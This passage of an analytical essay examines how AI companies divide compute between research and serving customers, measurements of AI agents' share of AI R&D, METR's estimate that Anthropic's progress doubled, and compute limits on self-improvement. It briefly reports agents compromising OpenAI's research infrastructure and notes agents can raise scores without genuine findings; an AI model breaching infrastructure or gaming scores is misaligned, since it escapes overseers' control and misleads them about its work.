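The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra chip worth a little less than the one before. The 20 is the research minimum, in thousands of chips. As research gets close to that minimum, the formula's value falls without limit, so the company will give up almost anything else to stay above it.

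Another thousand chips would add about 50/(x − 20) in research and 50/y in serving. These are equal when y = x − 20. With 100 thousand chips in total, research gets 60 thousand and serving gets 40 thousand, and one more chip would be worth $1,250 a month in either use. If the company has only 50 thousand chips, research gets 35 thousand and serving gets 15 thousand. Research loses 25 thousand chips, but its share rises from 60% to 70%, and the shadow price rises from $1,250 to about $3,330 a month.

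Scarcity favours research in this example only because research has a minimum. If instead contracts oblige the company to keep 20 thousand chips for customers, and research has no minimum, the value becomes 50·ln(x) + 50·ln(y − 20), and the same shortage cuts research from 40% of the chips to 30%.

| Use with a minimum of 20 thousand chips | Research, with 100 thousand chips | Research, with 50 thousand chips | Shadow price per chip per month |
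|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 60 thousand (60%) | 35 thousand (70%) | $1,250, rising to $3,330 |
| Serving | 40 thousand (40%) | 15 thousand (30%) | $1,250, rising to $3,330 |
| Neither | 50 thousand (50%) | 25 thousand (50%) | $1,000, rising to $2,000 |

If research has a minimum of r, serving has a minimum of s and the company has C chips in total, then

research share = 1/2 + (r − s)/(2C)

A shortage makes C smaller, so any difference between the minimums has a larger effect. By itself, scarcity favours whichever use has the firmer minimum, which is not necessarily research.

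Growth in supply has the opposite effect, so a research minimum could explain why OpenAI's research share fell in 2025, but a rise in the value of serving could explain it equally well. If the invented company with the research minimum valued serving twice as much, at 100·ln(y), research would drop from 60% to 47% of its 100 thousand chips with no change in supply.

Real minimums are also less strict than this. Anthropic's managers set the research minimum that Rao described, and they could lower it. A contract is more binding, but it may still allow slower service or some downtime.

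### What research is worth to a company

A better model wins customers, but usually not for long. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. Revenue from all its products was about $6 billion and inference costs were about $4 billion, which left $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before GPT-5's release. At that rate, repaying the research would have taken around ten months. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 after four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

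GPT-5 looks like a bad investment on these figures, but they leave out what would have happened without it. OpenAI would probably have lost customers if it had still been selling its previous models against Gemini 3 Pro, so some of the return on GPT-5 was revenue that OpenAI kept. The research behind GPT-5 also carries over into later models. Sevilla and colleagues don't conclude that OpenAI should have spent less.

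Falling behind on model quality hurts a lab's business, though perhaps not immediately. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. Its revenue still rose 47% in three months.

Companies also guard what they learn. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Companies have other reasons to keep evidence private, but this one makes sense only if a research lead is valuable and rivals can copy part of it.

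Research can also make future inference cheaper. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises measurements on five sets of tests, which show that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. Better hardware and other companies' research account for some of the fall, and competition passes much of the saving on to customers. A company that falls behind on efficiency must therefore charge more than its rivals or earn less on each request.

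In the worked example, efficiency research is worth the same whether compute is scarce or plentiful. Suppose researchers find a way to halve the compute that each request needs. With 40 thousand chips serving customers, the discovery is equivalent to adding another 40 thousand. With 15 thousand, it is equivalent to adding only another 15 thousand, but each of them is worth more. The two effects cancel exactly, so the discovery is worth about $35 million a month in both cases. Under a different value formula, scarcity could make the discovery worth more or less.

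Investors fund research that current customers don't pay for. They accept losses from a company that is growing fast. Uber, for example, accumulated $32.5 billion in losses over 14 years before its first profitable year. A new model helps persuade them to invest, even if the model itself loses money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. But even with investors' money, experiments take chips away from customers when chips are short.

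### What serving customers is worth

Serving users brings in revenue immediately, but some requests bring in much more than others. OpenAI had revenue of about $13.1 billion in 2025 and spent more than $8 billion on inference. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report in The Information that only about $4.5 billion of that spending went to serving paying users. OpenAI therefore earned about $2.90 for each dollar of compute it used for paying users, and almost nothing directly from the compute it used for free users. Free users may subscribe later, and OpenAI has begun to show some of them advertisements, which could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year. But a company short of chips this quarter would lose the least immediate revenue by cutting compute for free users.

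A customer is also worth more than this month's bill. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that existing customers were spending, on average, about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. A company that turns such a customer away loses that growth along with the current sale. The loss can be large, because about 250 of Anthropic's customers each spent more than $10 million in a year.

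Serving customers also produces usage data. Their requests show which tasks a model fails at and which ones people will pay for, and a company may train later models on some of these requests. The value of this data depends on the customers, since many contracts limit what a company may keep, and the company probably learns very little from another routine request after many like it.

Contracts make it more valuable to use compute for serving customers. A company risks penalties and lost business if it doesn't provide the capacity it has promised, and any company that has committed to pay for chips needs revenue to do so. By its amended filing in November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, while its quarterly revenue was $17 billion. Those payments, due over the coming years, will be hard to meet without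 far more paying customers.

### The trade-off between training and inference

Research and serving are partly interchangeable uses of compute, because a company can often give customers the same quality by spending more on either one. It can train a model for longer, or train a weaker one and use more compute on each request, for example by having it reason at greater length or by generating several answers and keeping the best. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that this pushes companies towards spending about equally on training and inference.

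The argument rests on a rule of thumb that using ten times as much training compute cuts the inference compute needed for the same quality by about nine tenths. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If it raises training to 10 and cuts inference to 10, its total falls from 101 to 20 with no loss of quality. By the same rule, a company that uses 100 on training and 1 on inference can cut its total to 20 by moving to 10 on each.

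The exchange need not be one for one. Suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^β lets a company divide its inference compute by 10^α. Starting from T units of training and I units of inference, a small step t along this trade-off makes the total

T·10^(βt) + I·10^(−αt)

The company has found the cheapest split when no small step lowers the total. This happens when βT = αI, and it gives

training share = α/(α + β)

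If ten times as much training compute cuts inference compute a hundredfold, then α = 2, β = 1 and training should get two thirds of the compute. A company that splits 300 units evenly could then cut its total to about 283 without losing performance by shifting towards training. If it starts with 200 units for training and 100 for inference, the same proportional shift raises the total to about 315. The best split would give one side at least ten times as much as the other only if α were at least ten times β or at most a tenth of it, and Epoch AI found no evidence of a tradeoff that lopsided.

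The formula doesn't include the total amount of compute, and the worked example sets no minimum for training or inference, so a shortage shrinks both in the same proportion.

OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025 fits the argument less closely than it seems to, because the formula covers only the training of the models that customers use, not experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs in 2024 and nearly four times as much on inference. That gap is within the factor of ten that Epoch AI had in mind.

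Epoch AI also lists ways the argument could fail. The known methods of trading training for inference may run out, memory may limit inference more than training, and companies have to decide how much to train before they know how many customers they will have. The trade-off is evidence that neither training nor inference will shrink to almost nothing, but it is weaker evidence for any particular split of compute between them.

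### Whether ordinary work or research pays more

These considerations don't settle which use is worth more in the long run. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that automating ordinary work is. It challenges the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all named scientific research as a main way for AI to benefit the world.

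Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will create most of its value in general work rather than in R&D. They base this partly on American growth since 1988, in which output per hour of work has risen about 1.9% a year. Official estimates attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to private R&D, and Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for public R&D, bringing R&D's share to about 20%. Investment in machines, buildings and other capital explains about half. They also estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, some five times the effect of 1% more R&D. Their conclusion also rests on spending, since the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in R&D.

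They add that a company that does R&D captures only part of the benefit, because others copy the results. Research is also harder to automate than it looks. They judged that six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job need only abstract reasoning, while the others require laboratory work, equipment or coordination with people. By the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, they argue, it will be able to do most other jobs too. They therefore expect AI companies to earn more from agents that browse the web and operate office software than from models that assist scientists.

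This argument is about total value, but a company short of compute needs to know how much the next chip will add. By Erdil and Barnett's own figures, a dollar of extra R&D labour adds roughly four times as much to output as a dollar of extra ordinary labour. This is because 1% more labour adds 0.6% to output but costs 20 times as much as 1% more R&D labour, which adds about 0.12%. The comparison is crude, since R&D needs equipment as well as people, its benefits take years to arrive, and AI may not be equally good at both kinds of work. But it shows how it could make sense to use the first chips for research even if ordinary work, of which there is so much more, eventually produces most of the value.

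However, the fourfold difference is a gain to society. A manufacturer will pay for AI research help only up to what it expects to earn from the results, regardless of the benefits to its competitors and their customers. An AI company that sells to the highest bidder therefore has no reason to favour research for those wider benefits. Growth statistics also don't capture much of the value of a cure, which is worth far more to patients than the output it adds.

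AI research differs from other uses of compute because the company that does it also uses the results. Better models can do more kinds of ordinary work, which the company sells. AI research could therefore be the most profitable use of a chip today even if all the later revenue came from office tasks. Erdil and Barnett would reply that AI improves mainly because companies use more compute, and that a shortage of compute for experiments would soon halt any acceleration that came from AI researchers alone.

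They also pointed out in 2025 that tools for automating code had not dramatically accelerated research, but that evidence is now out of date. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as before, with much of the speed-up probably due to AI. This weakens the claim that ordinary jobs will come first, at least for AI research, where nearly all the work happens on computers, but it has little bearing on medical research. Full automation has not arrived either. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its own assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing all its research scientists and engineers.

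### Anthropic's case for closing the loop

Anthropic presents AI research as a way to keep up with rivals. Mowshowitz reads its share filing to mean that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", and that it expects to lose to competitors if it fails. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for a future stage in which agents build and train models themselves, so that Claude continuously improves Claude. Anthropic wrote there that this stage had not arrived and was not inevitable.

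The competitive reasoning is sound if a rival can use its AI to speed up its own AI development. Anthropic's safety policy describes doubling the pace as making two years' worth of ordinary progress in one. If one of two equally advanced companies doubled its pace, the other would be six months of ordinary progress behind after six months. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for only four months, so a gap of that size could put a company a whole generation of products behind.

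But closing the loop may not be necessary, because a company that doesn't try loses little if none of its rivals can do it. Anthropic also made the claim that it is necessary in a document meant to sell shares, where it benefits from justifying its large research budget. Even if the claim is true, the next chip need not go to research. A company that must reach a certain level of research to survive has a high research minimum, as in the worked example, but above that minimum it still has to compare the value of running one more experiment with the value of serving one more customer.

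### Value to the company and value to society

Part of what a company gains from a research lead is a loss to someone else. If Anthropic releases a better model and a customer switches from OpenAI, Anthropic counts all the revenue as a gain, while society gains only the difference in quality between the two models. When all the companies speed up, none gets ahead, though users still get better models. Competition for the lead can therefore make research worth more to each company than to society. Spillovers have the opposite effect, because rivals and customers get benefits the company can't charge for.

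The risks also fall largely outside the company. Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so a calculation of company value would leave out most of the harm from such an event. Because spillovers are a reason to give AI research more compute and these risks are a reason to give it less, we can't tell from economic theory alone whether companies give it too much or too little. The answer depends mostly on how likely one thinks the worst outcomes are.

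Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some room to consider these costs. Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But Anthropic doesn't say on the filing's opening pages how much weight each should get, and a duty to balance them doesn't determine how many chips research should get.

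On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Less than two months later, METR published its finding that Anthropic's own pace had about doubled (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Much of the acceleration came before Amodei's essay, so it doesn't show that Anthropic ignored its chief executive. But the company has said that it won't stop alone. According to Fortune (2026), it would support a pause only if several well-resourced frontier developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. This may be a convenient excuse, but it is also what we would expect from the incentives. A company that cut its research alone would be the only one to lose customers, while everyone would share the reduction in risk, which could be small if its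 rivals carried on.

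## How AI agents are used in AI research

When an AI company gives compute to research, some of it now goes to agents that write and run the experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, reports that the company's agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff until June 2026. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, roughly equal to one agent running around the clock for each person at work. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's scheme, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing the study, building the code and data, running the study, analysing the results and communicating them. Agents produced more output of every kind in August than in January, but very little of it was high-level planning.

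### One research task, step by step

Humans still mostly choose which research questions to study, such as whether a small model would learn faster if its training data came in a different order. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Planning's share of the agents' output probably understates how much they help with it, since a plan may take a paragraph and the code for it thousands of lines.

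Anthropic tested its models' judgement more directly for *When AI builds itself*. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

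Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so it also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher chose well. The models beat the researcher in only about 20% of these. Given the two rates, a model would beat the researcher on most decisions only if more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions were bad. Researchers presumably do better than that, so a model like Mythos Preview was more useful for questioning a plan than for choosing one.

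By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, compared with a few per cent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. A researcher describes a change, and the agent writes the code, runs it and fixes what fails. Another copy of Claude then checks the change for bugs. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai.

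Agents are much worse at writing some kinds of code. OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026), estimated that agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. That code has to be correct and fast across many chips, which may be why agents often fail at it.

The experiment then has to run on the company's chips, and the first attempt often fails for reasons unrelated to the idea. OpenAI's researchers used to take such problems to colleagues on other teams. They now post fewer questions in the main internal help channel, and one team has stopped holding office hours because few people came. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. But as the newsletter The Rundown AI points out, the company also had more compute, so it is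 hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

While an experiment runs, an agent can watch for crashes and for measurements that drift from what the researcher expected. OpenAI put its agents' success rate in monitoring training runs at 79%, perhaps because a run produces a steady stream of numbers to check. Agents can also repair some failures. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic thinks a person would have needed two or three days.

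At the end of an experiment, the agent can compare the new model with the old one and summarise the difference, but a person still decides whether to trust the result. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents did nearly everything else. The project tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed their own experiments, shared their findings and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

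However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. An agent can raise a score without finding anything that works elsewhere, so the company needs further experiments to check whether a result carries over.

### How the companies measure the agents' share

Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The figure is one of a set of measures that Anthropic will publish regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). "Leads" is level AL4 on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, Claude does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises.

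*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned it a level. In August, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and none of it reached AL5. In February, Claude had led less than 1%.

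A Claude model graded Claude's role, which is a weakness, particularly because written records don't show how much thinking a person did before giving an instruction. But bias in the grading would not explain why the share of work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, provided Anthropic graded both months the same way. The 26% doesn't measure Claude's contribution to better models, because the work it leads could be more routine than the rest. AI-driven research used only about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in the July week the company reported.

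OpenAI estimated that when researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For the success rates in its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each task would take a person and decide whether the agent had succeeded. These rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

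Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. If they learned over the summer which ones agents handle well, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't changed. If they instead began delegating harder tasks, the change in the success rate would understate how much the agents improved. The doubling is good evidence that agents became more useful to OpenAI's researchers, but it doesn't mean that agents could do 46% of all two-to-four-hour tasks in AI research.

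We also can't use these numbers to compare companies. Anthropic reported a 76% success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks in May, 50 percentage points higher than six months before, but it used a Claude judge and its own definition of difficulty. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warned in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much real research AI has automated, so internal data are needed. For now, outsiders get such data almost entirely from companies' "patchy, voluntary releases", as described in *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

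### What a researcher's agents cost

The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, consumed $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to the November report, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Some of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the heaviest users consumed as much as $23,000 worth a day.

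At $2,400 a day, a researcher's agents would cost $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, or one and a half times an assumed salary of $400,000. The average is probably well above the median, because a few people use far more than everyone else. In August, a researcher at the 90th percentile already used more than $7,000 a day.

But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. List prices have to cover research, salaries and any profit as well as chips. In 2025 OpenAI earned about $2.90 for each dollar of compute it used for paying users. If the same ratio applied to the tokens its researchers use, $2,400 of tokens would need about $830 of compute, or roughly $210,000 a year. This estimate is rough because the ratio mixes subscriptions with sales by the token and has probably changed since.

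When chips are scarce, the list price matters again, because OpenAI may have to turn away a customer who would have paid $2,400 for those tokens. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, OpenAI loses little more than the cost of electricity.

These figures also exclude the chips that the agents' experiments run on. An agent may need only a few dollars' worth of tokens to write and launch a training run that occupies hundreds of chips for a day. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the capital share of AI R&D spending, the part spent on compute and other equipment instead of people. This share should rise as agents take over work, but it would also rise if a company ran larger experiments or paid more to rent chips.

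### METR's study of Anthropic

Companies can more easily describe how much work their agents do than show how much faster their models improve as a result. METR studied this effect at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed employees in about fifteen sessions and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

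METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with their pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
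| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models together | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gets a lower figure when it adds other developers' models, and it gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

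*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when Anthropic's newest internal models were added. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at the public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. METR's result surprised some well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

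METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in the improvement of Anthropic's models. If the pace has doubled, the models would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without help from AI. The 80% does not apply to the whole period since October 2025, because METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration late that year. Training compute is the most obvious alternative explanation, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

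Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. The estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

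*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic was more cautious in the public version, where it described a substantial speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor of just under 2, and it called a factor above 2 plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

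The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Why AI research comes early even without a shortage

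AI companies would have good reasons to use agents on AI research first even if they had all the chips they wanted. Many steps in this research produce a result a computer can check, such as a test score or the time a program takes to run. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

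Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as real-world training speed-ups, because they depend on how much the starting code can be improved. But tasks with automatic checks let an agent try hundreds of versions without waiting for a person. They also suit reinforcement learning, so a company can train its models on this kind of work. Ordinary software has automatic tests too, so automatic checking can't be the only reason to begin with AI research.

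At Anthropic and OpenAI, the researchers who use agents work alongside the people who build them. When an agent fails, a researcher can show the failure to the team that trains the model, along with the code and records that explain it, which a customer may be unwilling or forbidden to share. The researcher also understands models well enough to know when not to trust one. And because anything that helps agents with AI research helps the company build the next agents, the company has more reason to fix these problems than equivalent ones in, say, accounting.

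An AI company can use its own models for research without a contract or an outside customer's security review, and usually without a regulator's permission. Its researchers can start using a model before the public gets it, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview. In medicine, by contrast, a promising result from an AI model still has to go through trials.

But a company can impose its own restrictions. On July 20, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored the service with tighter controls. On August 7, it moved Astra, its newest model at the time, to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models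 rose by 17.2%.

That rise offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models used about a quarter of the chips in this kind of work before the change, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI evidently found other research worth doing with the chips. Restricting one model may therefore do little to reduce a company's total research compute.

### From more code to better models

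At Anthropic, reported gains are smaller for measures closer to actual progress. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. METR found that the models were improving about twice as fast. The dates and baselines differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but there are good reasons for a gap this large.

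Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. Anthropic accepts that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below fourfold.

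Another reason is that agents speed up only part of the work. Suppose a fraction p of research time goes to tasks that agents make s times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If half of research time goes to coding and coding becomes eight times as fast, research becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would only double in speed. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already encountered it, because its staff now produce code faster than people can review it.

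By the same formula, if planning and review once took half of an engineer's time and each piece of code still needed as much of both, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued along these lines that eight times the code need not mean eight times the progress, although others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Since the amount of code rose eightfold, engineers must now be producing code that needs less human attention, or doing jobs they would once have skipped. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Such work benefits customers but doesn't necessarily improve the next model.

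The time it takes to check an agent's work also affects which tasks are worth delegating. An agent with a 46% chance of finishing a three-hour task saves the researcher about 83 minutes on average, before checking. If checking takes 20 minutes, delegation is worthwhile. For code that serves models, a 25% chance saves only 45 minutes on average, so delegation would lose time if checking took an hour. Agents can therefore become more useful without succeeding more often if their mistakes become easier to spot.

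Research judgement is harder to speed up. Sceptics argue that choosing the right problem matters most, and that agents will not drive progress until they can do that. Anthropic replies that big new ideas come years apart and that most progress is incremental, with researchers enlarging something, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. METR's result partly supports this, because the pace appears to have doubled while people were still choosing the problems. But a researcher who can test ten times as many ideas will usually test the best ones first, so the later ones should add less. Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas than the company has capacity to pursue, and OpenAI expects that compute may hold research back more as other bottlenecks ease.

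## How far a shortage of compute slows self-improvement

A compute shortage slows AI research only a little if more research labour can make up for the experiments that can't be run. Otherwise, adding AI agents soon stops helping.

### The loop, step by step

The self-improvement loop begins with better algorithms, meaning better methods and code for training and running models. With these, a company can train a more capable model using the same amount of compute. The company then runs copies of that model as research agents, which get more research done. Some of that research produces still better algorithms.

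The company needs chips to run the agents (internal inference), test their ideas (experimental compute) and train the next model. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time, so a company that runs more agents may have less compute left for the experiments those agents propose.

Better algorithms also let the same chips do more work. If an improvement halves the compute that each agent needs, the company can run twice as many agents. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) express the balance between these two effects as r, the number of times the efficiency of algorithms doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and r is exactly 1, each round of improvements supplies just enough extra agents to keep progress at a steady rate. Progress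 accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually slows if r is below 1.

Historical data from three fields of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide margins of error. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A shortage of compute for experiments could slow it, but Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include OpenAI and Anthropic staff, describe the evidence for this as mixed.

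### The elasticity formula

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other:

F = [αE^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

E is experimental compute, L is research labour by people or agents, and F is the research output they produce together. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company can get by with little of one if it has plenty of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can add. At σ = 1, where ρ is zero, the formula becomes E^α × L^(1−α).

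Suppose α is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. Research labour then rises tenfold while experimental compute stays fixed. At σ = 0.7, ρ is about −0.43 and 10^ρ is 0.37. The average of 1 and 0.37 is 0.69, and raising that to the power 1/ρ gives an output of 2.4.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | about 5 |
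| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

Research speed has a ceiling when ρ is negative because L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the compute term. At σ = 0.7, a company with today's experimental compute and an unlimited number of agents could do research at most five times as fast as it does now.

The table covers the case where the extra agents take no chips from experiments. But a company might have a fixed 100 units of research compute, with 90 for experiments and 10 for the agents that do all its research. At σ = 0.7, moving 20 units from experiments to agents triples the labour and raises output by 39%. If the chips for the new agents had come from outside research, the gain would have been 62%. When agents get 70 units and experiments only 30, output is 4% lower than at the start, even though the company has seven times as many agents. Output is highest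 when agents get about a third of the compute.

### Two estimates from the same data

To find out what σ is in AI research, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of labour and compute for the research they want to do. If so, σ is the slope in this relation:

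ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company would use about five times as much of it per employee if σ were 0.7, and about 380 times as much if σ were 2.58. The estimate from the data was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

But a fixed amount of compute allows fewer realistic tests as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which the input is the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs, calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments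 also grows.

The two versions disagree because, relative to wages, compute became much cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. As compute got cheaper, companies bought so much more of it per employee that it appears to replace labour easily. But frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew even faster than the price of compute fell. If companies could easily replace these experiments with researchers, they would have shifted their spending towards researchers. They shifted it towards compute instead, as one would expect if researchers can't do without the experiments.

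The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company and year, even though the second version is supposed to measure the effect of that number. A different but constant ratio wouldn't change the estimates of σ, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, the second one badly so. The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

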